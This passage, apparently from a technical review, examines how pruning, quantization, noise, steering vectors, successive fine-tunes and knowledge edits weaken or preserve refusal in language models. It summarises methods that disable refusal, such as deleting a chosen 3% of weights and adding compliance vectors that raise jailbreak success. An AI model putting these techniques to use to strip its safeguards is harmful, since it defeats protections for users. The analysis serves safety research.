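| Delete the smallest 10% | 2% |
| Delete the smallest 20% | 7% |
| Round to 4 bits in groups of 64 | 9% |
| Delete a random 3% | 17% |
| Delete the smallest 50% | 27% |
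| Delete a random 10% | 32% |
| Delete the largest 3% | 44% |

By this measure, deleting the smallest 20% of the weights changes a matrix slightly less than 4-bit rounding does, while deleting a random 3% changes it about twice as much.

### Deleting a chosen 3% of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that refusal depends on in two Llama 2 chat models. Their main method scored each weight with SNIP, the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change, in either direction, if the weight were zero. They calculated the scores separately for refusals and for ordinary instructions, then deleted weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

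Before the deletions, the 7-billion-parameter model refused all 100 harmful test requests. After losing less than 3% of its weights, it responded to over 90% of them without a refusal phrase. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, down from 58%. Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, so a fall from 58% to 50% would remove about 40% of the model's lead over guessing. A related low-rank edit left accuracy at 58%, while 71% of the requests drew no refusal.

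When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest refusal scores, including those the model uses to follow ordinary instructions, it stopped refusing requests entirely. But it also lost most of its other abilities, and its accuracy fell to about 35%.

Relative to its effect on refusal, random deletion did much more general damage than chosen deletion. In a separate experiment, randomly deleting 10% of the weights reduced accuracy to below 50% and made the model noticeably less safe. Deleting the weights with the lowest refusal scores hardly affected accuracy and made the model slightly more resistant to attack.

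These comparisons match the number of deleted weights but not the size of the error. In the bell-curve calculation, deleting a random 10% of weights causes an error about 14 times as large as deleting the smallest 10%. A weight's size is part of its score, so the lowest-scoring weights probably tend to be small, though they aren't exactly the smallest, and the chosen 3% may be larger than average. Size could therefore explain some of the damage, but it can't easily explain why refusal collapsed while much of the model's general ability survived.

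*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses a stricter control, a random set of weights that matches the chosen set on everything except the importance score. Its score also keeps the sign of each weight's effect, which SNIP discards by taking the absolute value. Without the sign, a method can select both weights that support refusal and weights that oppose it, and their effects partly cancel. The paper reports that Wei and colleagues' method deletes about 2,600 times as many weights as the paper's own method, with similar effects on behavior.

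Deleting a few weights can disable refusal, but freezing those weights during fine-tuning isn't enough to preserve it. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest refusal scores and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples. After 100 examples, the model failed to refuse 89% of harmful requests with two thirds of its weights frozen, compared with 94% with none frozen. Freezing helped more after only ten examples, when the model failed to refuse 23% of harmful requests with freezing and 53% without.

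### Where refusal is stored

Another way to find the weights that matter is to copy them into a different model. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. Their largest test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, plus 100 harmless prompts to measure excessive refusal.

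| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Everything in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Everything in the second half | 44 | 7 |

Zong and colleagues conclude that most of the refusal behavior comes from the weights in the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Copying the MLP weights produced 7.6 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. However, these models have about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, so the difference may be due more to how many weights were copied than to which ones.

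A fairer comparison is between MLP blocks of equal size. When the researchers copied four layers at a time, copying layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero) produced 13 refusals in 100 prompts, the next best block produced 11, and the others produced 4 to 8. A gap of two refusals could easily be chance. But layers 8 to 11 also ranked first in all six smaller searches, which covered two pairs of models, so refusal seems somewhat concentrated there.

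The blocks' effects did not simply add up. As the researchers added blocks in the order that helped most, refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 when they added the last one. The second block added 16 refusals, though on its own it had produced at most seven. In a smaller test of 30 prompts, the last block reduced refusals from 24 to 19. A first-order approximation sums the effects of separate weight changes, so it cannot capture interactions like these.

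### What ordinary pruning does to refusal

People who prune a model usually want to save computation, and they choose which weights to remove without considering refusal. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under several common settings. SparseGPT, one of the methods tested, deletes weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, much as GPTQ adjusts weights to compensate for rounding.

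| Pruning | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 0.4% | 71.2 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 68.2 |
| Wanda, 20% | 9.3% | 0.8% | 70.4 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 69.5 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 17.3% | 1.1% | 58.1 |
| SparseGPT, two in every four | 25.0% | 2.8% | 42.1 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 24.6 |

Removing 20% of the weights barely changed the rate of harmful answers, whichever method was used. At 50%, the rate depended on the layout of the deletions. Both SparseGPT versions in the table delete half the weights, but one must delete exactly two in every group of four, a regular layout that some chips can process faster. This restriction raised the rate of harmful answers from 17.3% to 25.0% and made the model considerably less capable. Both versions also refused more harmless requests, so they became worse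 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Magnitude pruning at 50% reduced harmful answers, but the pruned model solved none of the coding or math problems. It probably gave fewer harmful answers because it could no longer give many useful answers of any kind.

Deleting whole layers had a more consistent effect. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), it lowered refusal rates for unsafe prompts in every family of small models tested, from 66–97% to 29–51%. One Qwen model originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and some retraining without safety examples, it refused 50% and 6%. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, from 46 points to 44, so the model seems to have become less inclined to refuse any prompt, while still distinguishing unsafe prompts from harmless ones about as well as before. Retraining with safety examples restored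 the original pattern, including the excessive refusals.

Deleting weights can also strengthen refusal. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) selects weights to remove to make a model safer. On one set of harmful requests, this raised the refusal rate from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruned model assigned more probability to refusal phrases and less to the opening words of unsafe replies. Wei and colleagues also saw a slight gain after deleting the lowest-scoring weights. Still, the ordinary pruning methods tested here lowered refusal more often than they raised it.

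### From weight errors to a steering vector

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that someone adds to a model's activations to change its behavior. An error in the weights can have much the same effect. If h(x; w) is a layer's activation for the input x when the weights are w, then a small error e changes it by

h(x; w + e) − h(x; w) ≈ J(x)e

where J(x) is a table of the rates at which each activation changes with each weight. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, call this the *pushforward* of the weight change. Averaging J(x)e over many inputs gives a single vector v, which contains perhaps 4,096 numbers even if the error involves billions of weights. On any particular input, the activation moves by v plus a remainder, and the remainders average to zero.

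Suppose (with invented numbers) that an error moves the activations for three prompts by −0.5, −0.3 and −0.4 along the refusal direction. The average is −0.4, so on these prompts the error acts roughly like a steering vector that weakens refusal by that amount. A different random error could just as easily average +0.4.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared the effect of one training step with a steering vector in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, using statements labeled true or false. They measured the average shift the step caused in the activations. Separately, they built the steering vector by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In the later layers, the cosine between the shift and the steering vector reached 0.58. Two random vectors in this model's 896 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

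Adding the training step's shift to the original model's activations, without changing its weights, raised accuracy by up to 10 points. The separately built vector had a similar effect. The similarity held only at a learning rate of 0.0001. At 0.001, the step was too large for the linear approximation. The test covered one small model and one task, but it shows that a change spread over all of a model's weights can behave much like one added vector.

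*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) built vectors from the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. Adding such a vector produced harmful behavior on unrelated tasks without changing the weights. The average shift in activations can therefore reproduce at least part of fine-tuning's effect on behavior.

Random vectors have less effect, but they can still lower a model's accuracy. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also built vectors from random weight changes that had improved a model's score, and compared them with random vectors of the same length in 14 combinations of model and test. The random vectors changed accuracy by between −6.6 and +5.7 points. The selected vectors did better in nine of the 14 cases according to the paper's text, though its table shows them ahead in all 14, sometimes by less than a point. One selected vector raised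 OLMo-7B's score on the target test by 1.2 points but lowered its scores on other tests by 17 points on average.

### Edits repeated at every token and layer

A weight error affects every token the model processes, and errors in many layers can contribute to the same shift. Suppose each of 32 layers moves the activations by 0.03 along the refusal direction. The residual stream carries each layer's output forward, so shifts with the same sign add up to 0.96 by the last layer. If the signs were random, the total would typically be about 0.17.

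Independent shifts also partly cancel across tokens. If attention gives 100 earlier tokens equal weight, a shift they all share comes through at full size, while independent shifts shrink to about a tenth. A steering vector added at every token is a shared shift, and so is the average shift that a weight error causes across tokens. Noise drawn separately for each token is independent, so it has to be larger to have the same effect through attention.

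These sums assume that the shift doesn't affect what the layers add, which is only roughly true. In the model that Chen and colleagues studied, each layer's new rounding error partly cancelled the error from earlier layers. Later layers might also partly cancel a deliberate edit, or they might amplify it.

### Side effects of harmless steering

Many steering vectors are used for purposes unrelated to safety, such as changing a model's tone or format. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) explains that they can still interfere with refusal because models store many concepts in overlapping directions. A random vector would have almost no component along the refusal direction, but a steering vector of length 10 has a component of −1 if its cosine with that direction is −0.1.

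*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested steering vectors for a range of behaviors. On plainly worded harmful requests, the vectors typically changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates, the increases often exceeded 30 points for some behaviors. Jailbreak prompts probably leave the model only narrowly refusing many requests, so the same shift in activations reverses more refusals. Larger Qwen models also changed more than smaller ones, although they gave fewer harmful answers before steering.

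*Steering Externalities* (2026) studied two vectors with ordinary purposes. One made models more willing to comply, and the other made them answer in JSON, a format for structured data. The compliance vector raised the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 20% to 34%, and the JSON vector raised it to 26%. A vector that encourages compliance could easily encourage it on harmful requests too. The JSON result is more surprising, but a model may be less likely to start with a refusal when its reply has to open with a bracket.

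### Random noise and lost refusals

Several studies report that random noise weakens refusal. If random errors pushed refusal up as often as down, the average refusal rate would stay about the same. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) that noise in a model's activations degrades its safety guardrails, and then tests noise in both the weights and the activations.

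The table shows the paper's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Weight noise is in the paper's own units, and activation noise is relative to the normal spread of the activations. The last three columns give the percentage of harmful requests that did not get a safe reply, according to two classifiers and a search for refusal phrases.

| Change | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard | No refusal phrase |
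|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| Activation noise, 5% | 9.6 | 14.2 | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| Activation noise, 10% | 15.9 | 25.7 | 37.3 | 31.5 |
| Activation noise, 12% | 22.3 | 23.3 | 62.7 | 56.0 |

Every kind of noise raised all three measures, whereas Kaya's random errors had an average effect close to zero. The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues used much larger noise. Even their weakest weight noise raised perplexity considerably more than 4-bit rounding did.

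The perplexities show that curvature caused most of this damage. The model's average loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, rose above the original model's by 0.23 at noise level 1, 0.52 at level 1.5 and 0.92 at level 2. These increases are in the ratio 1 to 2.24 to 3.99, so they grew almost exactly with the square of the noise level, as damage from curvature does. The 4-bit weights raised the loss by only 0.087, which by the same rule is what noise at a level of about 0.6 would do.

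If the effect on refusal also grows with the square of the noise, noise at level 0.6 would raise harmful compliance by about 1 to 1.5 points. With six random errors per model, Kaya could easily have missed an effect that small. The extrapolation is rough, because it applies one model's result to others and because the HarmBench figures rise more slowly than the square of the noise.

Margins may also contribute. If most refusals have similar margins, as the KV cache study suggested, noise much smaller than those margins flips almost none of them, while larger noise flips many. Llama-3-8B already refuses most harmful requests, so most flips would be toward compliance.

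Some of the apparent harm is probably incoherent text. At 12% activation noise, the HarmBench classifier found fewer harmful replies than at 10%, while the other two measures rose sharply. The most extreme case is Qwen2-7B with both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits. Its perplexity exceeded 3,000, so its replies were almost certainly gibberish. HarmBench labeled none of them harmful, Llama Guard labeled 72% unsafe, and none contained a refusal phrase. Even with weight noise at level 2, HarmBench's rate for this model fell from 29.7% to 24.9%, while Llama Guard's rose from 30.7% to 39.0%.

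But the size of a change doesn't fully explain its effect on behavior. Rounding Llama-3-8B's weights to 4 bits raised harmful compliance by about 10 points on all three measures, while level-1 weight noise raised it by only 3 or 4 points, even though the noise increased perplexity more. In Qwen2-7B, rounding to 4 bits lowered the harmful compliance rate by about 2 points on both classifiers. As in Kaya's study, the effect of rounding depended on the model and was out of proportion to the general damage.

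Liu and colleagues' tests of their proposed remedy also suggest how much the details of rounding matter. They gave Llama-3-8B 100 steps of safety training, then ten steps of refinement meant to make its refusals more stable under random weight changes. They made three versions, refining different layers in each. At 16 bits, all three had almost identical perplexities and the same rates on all three safety measures. After rounding to 4 bits, their rates on the HarmBench classifier were 9.0%, 11.3% and 13.7%.

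Liu and colleagues credit the best result to refining the right layers. But with weight noise at level 2, all three versions had a rate of 10.7%, so the choice of layers made no difference there. The refinements may also have moved some weights just far enough to round to different values, which would give three nearly identical models different rounding errors.

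## Several changes made to the same model

A company may fine-tune a chat model on medical questions, fine-tune it again on legal ones and round its weights to 4 bits. An app may then run the model at a higher sampling temperature. The effects of these changes on refusal may add up. They may also compound, making the combined effect larger than their sum, or offset each other, making it smaller.

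### Cross terms

Let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be the weight changes that the successive alterations make. The final model has weights w + δ₁ + δ₂ + …, and the Taylor expansion used for a single error now gives

change in score ≈ Σⱼ (g·δⱼ + ½ δⱼᵀHδⱼ) + Σⱼ<ₖ δⱼᵀHδₖ

The first sum adds up the effects each change would have on its own. The second has one *cross term* for each pair of changes. Hδ₁ is how much the first change alters the gradient, so δ₁ᵀHδ₂ is the extra effect δ₂ has because δ₁ came before it.

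A researcher can estimate a cross term without computing H by testing each change alone and then both together. Suppose a fine-tune lowers a refusal score by 0.3 logits, a rounding error lowers it by 0.1, and the two together lower it by 0.5. The cross term is about −0.1. Ten changes form 45 pairs, so even small cross terms could matter if they share a sign.

This calculation treats each δ as fixed, but a second round of training starts from the weights left by the first. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) expands two consecutive training updates. If G₁ and G₂ are the two gradients at the starting weights, H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians of the two training losses, and η is the learning rate, the weights move by about −η(G₁ + G₂) + η²H₂G₁, plus corrections within each update. Swapping the order replaces H₂G₁ with H₁G₂, so for small updates the order affects only the smaller, second-order part. *On Task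 Vectors and Gradients* (2025) finds that training on several tasks separately and summing the weight changes differs from joint training only in second-order and higher terms.

Order can matter much more when the changes are large or of different kinds. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) tested 417 combinations of compression, unlearning and *knowledge editing*, which changes particular facts in a model. Facts inserted by fine-tuning were lost much faster when the model was pruned afterwards than when it was pruned beforehand. Editing before quantizing worked better with GPTQ, but quantizing first worked better with AWQ. General test scores were a poor guide to whether a combination had worked.

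### Ten changes of 1.5 points

Suppose ten successive changes each shift harmful compliance by 1.5 percentage points, and their effects add without interacting. If they all raise it, the total is 15 points. If each is equally likely to raise or lower it, the total is typically 1.5 × √10, or about 4.7 points, in either direction.

Suppose a developer approves each version if its compliance rate is within 5 points of its predecessor's. All ten versions would pass. If the developer instead compared each version with the original model, the series of ten increases would fail at the fourth change, when the total reaches 6 points. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the rate, the last version would still differ from the original by at least 6 points about 34% of the time.

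Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem for diagnostic software that manufacturers update after approval. In its framework, an acceptable update must improve at least one measure and may worsen the others by no more than a set margin. Each update in a series could therefore improve one measure and slightly worsen another.

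The simulations compared several approval rules, including one that tests each update against the current version and one that tests it against the first approved version. Bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that did not control the error rate over the whole series of tests. Comparing with the first version limits the total decline, but an improved model can still slip back to the original's level, and if each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, some will get through.

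### Fine-tuning for one field after another

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how safety changes over successive fine-tunes. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal tasks, then programming, using rank-16 adapters and 5,000 examples per field. In a longer test, they added finance and science. Their safety score averages the refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of social bias.

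| Training method | Original | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeGrad is an earlier method that removes the part of each training gradient that conflicts with safety. Four other baselines, including two designed to stop models forgetting earlier tasks, had safety scores between 48.7 and 61.3 after training on the first three fields. With ordinary LoRA, the MMLU score fell only from 46.1% to 44.8% over those fields, so a check of general ability would have missed most of the damage. Mistral-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with its safety score falling from 88.7 to 39.2.

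The losses accumulated in one direction. Guo and colleagues say the losses compounded, because the model trained with ordinary LoRA lost 13.1 points, then 16.8, then 17.9. But each loss came from different data, and Cao and colleagues found that programming data weakened refusal far more often than medical questions did. The losses may therefore have grown because of the order of the datasets. The final score was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six possible orders of the three fields, as expected if the effects roughly add. Training the original model on each dataset alone would show whether the effects add.

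SafeAnchor tries to keep each fine-tune away from the weight changes that affect safety most:

1. It computes gradients on 500 safety examples and uses the Fisher matrix to find the most sensitive directions in each layer's adapter. About eight directions account for 90% of the variation.
2. During training, it removes most of each gradient's component along those directions. An added penalty discourages changes in the model's replies to the safety examples.
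3. After each field, it measures refusal on 200 harmful prompts. If the rate has fallen more than 5% below the original model's, it runs 200 steps of repair training on a mixture of safety examples and data from the current field.
4. It then recalculates the sensitive directions, because the weights have moved.

Most of the benefit came from removing gradient components. The strictest form of this raised the final score after three fields from 43.6 to 79.6, but lowered performance on the medical, legal and programming tests by 4.4 points. The complete method reached 85.2 and lowered performance on those tests by only 1.3 points. It reached 80.1 when the directions were not recalculated, which suggests that some directions that are safe to change at the start become unsafe later.

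The repair step ran only three times in 15 fine-tunes and raised the monitored score by 2.7 points on average. It is unclear how that score relates to the main, combined score. The paper defines the monitored score as a refusal rate but derives the repair threshold of 86.8 from the combined score's starting value of 91.4. Every run finished the third field with a monitored score above the threshold, yet the combined score averaged 85.2, so the two can't be the same measure.

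Even SafeAnchor's small losses add up, much as in the ten-change example. No fine-tune lowered the score by more than 2.7 points, so each version would pass a check that allowed a 5-point drop from the previous version. But compared with the original, the model had lost 6.2 points after the third field and 9.8 after the fifth.

Choosing the training data can also slow the decline in safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) leaves out examples with large gradients during successive fine-tunes. This preserved safety well in Qwen models and modestly in Llama 3.1, regardless of task order.

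### Fine-tuning a quantized model

Many users quantize a model and then train an adapter on top of the frozen, rounded weights. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) compared this with fine-tuning at full precision. The training data mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples. Attack success is the harmful compliance rate, and the summary score measures overlap with reference summaries.

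| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Adapter | Attack success | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Ordinary LoRA | 89.42% | 41.23 |
| Full precision | Projected (SafeLoRA) | 0.19% | 45.20 |
| GPTQ | Ordinary LoRA | 83.65% | 44.39 |
| GPTQ | Projected (SafeLoRA) | 0.19% | 44.07 |

The two changes didn't compound, since the quantized model ended up slightly less compliant. But the harmful examples had already eliminated most refusals, so quantization could do little more damage. The gap of about 6 points is also close to the 5-point median that Cao and colleagues saw from changing the random seed, so quantization may not have offset any of the harm.

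*SafeLoRA* repairs the adapter after training. It uses the full-precision chat model and its pretrained version to define a *safety subspace*, a set of weight directions associated with safety training. SafeLoRA then replaces the adapter's change with its projection onto that subspace wherever the two differ too much. The subspace calculated at full precision still worked on the quantized model, with almost no loss in summary quality. These are initial results from one model, and Le suggests that coarser rounding might require a subspace calculated from the rounded weights.

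Quantization can also be designed to offset an earlier change. *Q-realign* (2026) takes a fine-tuned model that has lost some of its safety and adjusts the quantization step to recover it.

### Quantization and sampling temperature

The *temperature* T is the number by which every logit is divided before the softmax. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. Changing the temperature does not change the weights, but it can interact with changes to them.

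In the invented bank-robbery example, the refusal token leads the answer token by 0.4 logits. With greedy decoding, the model always refuses, while at a temperature of 1 it answers 40% of the time. If rounding shifts the gap by 0.5 logits, the answer token leads by 0.1, and the model always answers with greedy decoding but only 52% of the time at a temperature of 1. Compared with greedy decoding without rounding, rounding alone raises compliance by 100 percentage points, temperature alone by 40, and both together by 52, so the two changes partly offset each other.

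If rounding narrows the gap by only 0.2 logits, the model still refuses under greedy decoding, but compliance at a temperature of 1 rises from 40% to 45%. The combined effect of the two changes is now slightly larger than the sum of their separate effects. A large set of prompts will contain both cases, so the average interaction could be small.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models at three precisions and six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six other models judged about 322,000 replies. The interaction index, which is negative when the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. The effects of quantization and temperature therefore mostly added up or offset each other, with little sign of compounding.

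Four-bit AWQ lowered attack success or left it unchanged in seven of the nine models, which does not support a general shift toward compliance. In Kadadekar's audit, by contrast, most AWQ builds refused less often. The clearest exception among the nine models was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe before quantization, whose attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Temperature mainly made decisions less stable. In vulnerable models, instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Users can still be at risk when the average is unchanged, because the same request can be repeated. If a model complies with a request 40% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 92% of the time.

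Temperature didn't much change the effect of rounding the KV cache either. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* repeated its tests on four models at a temperature of 0.6, and the share of refusals lost stayed within 5 percentage points of the result with greedy decoding in every run.

Outside safety, a higher temperature can offset some of the damage from severe quantization. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) found that a 3-bit Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0.6 spread its probabilities about as widely as the original did at 0.74. Matched random noise in the logits did not have this effect. The wider spread is roughly equivalent to multiplying every margin by 0.81, which fits the account that quantization shrinks margins.

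Raising the temperature worked better than lowering it. At 0.6, the 3-bit model solved 23.7% of a set of math problems, and 89% of its replies ran to the length limit, often because it was repeating itself. At 1.01, with no cutoff on unlikely tokens, it solved 51.0%. Where rounding had lowered the rank of the original model's top-ranked token, the higher temperature made that token more likely to be chosen. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a smaller gain for a 2-bit Qwen3-32B, from 60.6% to 65.0%, when the temperature rose from 0 to 0.6. An 8-billion-parameter model gained only about a point and still looped in 90% of its answers.

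### Editing thousands of facts

Knowledge editing gives the clearest example of compounding, because researchers can make thousands of similar changes in a row. One common approach treats a matrix W in an MLP as a table of facts. An input k represents the subject, such as the United States, and the output Wk carries information about it, such as the name of its president. To replace the old output v_old with a new one, v_new, the simplest editor adds

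ΔW = (v_new − v_old)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

This changes the output for k to exactly v_new and has no effect on inputs at right angles to k. The inputs for real subjects overlap, so later edits can disturb earlier ones.

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) made up to 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The norm of the edited matrices rose with every edit. It ended at more than ten times its original value with the editing method MEMIT, and at twice its original value with another method, AlphaEdit.

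*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this growth to a feedback loop. Each edit tends to replace an output with a longer one, which enlarges W. The larger W then leads the editor to choose an even longer output for the next fact. If each edit enlarged the norm of W by 0.1%, the norm would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and 148 times after 5,000. Without the feedback, if each edit added 0.1% of the original norm, the norm would be only six times its original size after 5,000 edits.

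In tests on Llama-3-8B, editing collapsed after about 400 edits with MEMIT and 4,000 with AlphaEdit. Rescaling every new output to a fixed length measured on the original model postponed the collapse to about 1,500 edits with MEMIT and more than 21,000 with AlphaEdit. Single edits still worked about as well as they did without rescaling.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, calculated how large the norm of the weights can become in the worst case. It can grow in proportion to the number of edits when editors don't account for earlier edits, and with the logarithm of that number when they are designed to preserve them. After each edit, their own method gives the same matrix as solving for all the edits together, and its limit doesn't depend on the number of edits. These limits assume that individual edits stay bounded in size, so they don't contradict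 the exponential growth, in which the edits themselves keep getting larger.

After 10,000 single edits with this method, Qwen3-8B still produced the new fact 91.3% of the time. Its MMLU accuracy was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits, but the norm of one edited layer rose from 170 to 212 over the same period. The tests covered only facts and language ability, so they don't show whether the model's refusal behavior would also have been preserved.

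## Why a bound on each weight's error says little about behavior

Rounding a weight to the nearest value on the quantization grid moves it by at most half a quantization step, as long as the weight lies within the grid's range. This guarantee holds for any model and prompt, and fine-tuning, pruning and knowledge editing lack it. But it limits changes in the model's decisions much less tightly than changes in its weights.

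### From half a step to a changed decision

In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each output is a sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over those inputs. With a quantization step of 0.01, rounding moves each weight by at most 0.005. This changes the output by e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + …, where eᵢ is the error in weight i. If every input is +1 or −1, the change is largest when every error is at its limit and has the same sign as its input, which gives 4,096 × 0.005, or about 20.5. For the same inputs, weights of about 0.02 in size typically give an output of around 1.3, so the bound on each weight's error allows an output error about 16 times as large as the output.

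The typical error in the output is far smaller. Errors spread evenly between −0.005 and +0.005 have a standard deviation of 0.0029, so 4,096 independent ones typically add up to about 0.18 (0.0029 × √4,096). But this holds only if the errors are unrelated to the inputs and to each other. If the errors averaged +0.0005, a twentieth of a step, and the inputs were all +1, the output would shift by about 2.

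Suppose this is the model's last layer, so its outputs are logits. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ranking of the tokens can't change if no logit moves by more than half the gap to its neighbor. In the invented bank-robbery example, the refusal token leads by 0.4 logits, so each logit can safely move by just under 0.2. With independent errors of about 0.18 in each logit, the refusal token would stay ahead about 94% of the time. To guarantee that it stays ahead, the step would have to be about 100 times smaller, which takes nearly seven more bits per weight.

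Errors in earlier layers loosen the guarantee further. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how far the gap between two outputs can move when every weight changes by up to ε. For the last layer, the limit is 2ε times the sum of its inputs' absolute values, or 41 logits in this example. Each layer that an earlier error passes through can multiply it by up to the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For a row of 4,096 weights of size 0.02, that sum is about 82, so two such layers raise the limit nearly 7,000-fold.

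This theorem covers every input and every pattern of errors, but only in simple feed-forward networks without attention. Tsai and colleagues tested it mainly on four-layer networks that recognize handwritten digits. They found the limit useful as a training target, since networks trained to keep it small lost about a third as much accuracy under 2-bit rounding as ordinary networks did. A limit of this kind would be far too loose to certify the behavior of a language model with dozens of layers.

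### Larger errors that do less harm

The size of each weight's error doesn't determine the damage. Nearest rounding makes every error as small as possible, but it isn't always the best way to round. In the ResNet-18 experiment by Nagel and colleagues, 100 randomly rounded versions were about as accurate on average as the one with nearest rounding, but they varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.52 points. Forty-eight of them beat the 52.29% accuracy of nearest rounding, and the best reached 63.06%, even though random rounding can move a weight by almost a full step.

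The explanation lies in how errors combine. The squared error in a layer's output, averaged over many inputs, is

average of (e·x)² = Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢeⱼ × average of xᵢxⱼ

The terms with i = j depend only on the size of each error. The others, called *cross terms*, also depend on signs. A cross term reduces the total if its two errors have opposite signs and their inputs usually have the same sign.

Suppose two weights are both 0.004 and their inputs are always 1. With a step of 0.01, nearest rounding moves both weights to 0, and the output is off by −0.008. If the second weight is rounded up to 0.01 instead, the errors are −0.004 and +0.006, and the output is off by +0.002. The second weight's error now exceeds 0.005, the maximum under nearest rounding, but the output's error is a quarter as large.

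Rounding every weight up, by contrast, raises the weights by half a step on average. In the 4,096-input layer with all inputs at +1, this would shift the output by about 20.5, as much as the worst case for nearest rounding. Neighboring pixels in an image usually have similar values, which probably explains why rounding all the weights up, or all of them down, reduced accuracy to 0.10%.

Nagel and colleagues built AdaRound on this. It chooses whether to round each weight up or down so as to keep the layer's average squared output error small. At 4 bits, it kept two image classifiers within 1% of their original accuracy. To justify this target, they assumed that the gradient of the loss is zero, that errors in different layers don't interact, and that the loss has a fixed sensitivity to each output of the layer. They consider it the best target available to a method that uses no information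 about the later layers. But the later layers determine which output errors affect refusal.

### How GPTQ offsets one error with others

GPTQ applies a similar idea to large language models. As Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, describe it, the tool first runs a small sample of text, the *calibration data*, through the model and records the inputs to each layer. It then works through each row of weights:

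1. It rounds the first weight to the nearest grid value.
2. It adjusts all the weights it has not yet rounded, so that they cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible on the calibration data.
3. It rounds the next weight, starting from the adjusted value, and continues to the end of the row.

Suppose the two inputs have the same average square, and let ρ be their average product divided by that average square. If GPTQ rounds the first weight from w to q, it adds ρ(w − q) to the second. In the example above, ρ is 1, so rounding the first weight from 0.004 to 0 raises the second from 0.004 to 0.008. The second weight then rounds to 0.01, which gives the better solution. If the inputs are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the result is the same as with nearest rounding.

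The half-step limit now applies to the adjusted weight instead of the original one. Zhang and colleagues constructed cases in which a weight's distance from its original value, measured in steps, grows with √N for a row of N weights. A 4-bit grid has only sixteen values, so a weight that moves this far may land outside its range. *OptRot* (2025) notes that forcing such weights back onto the grid can cause a large error.

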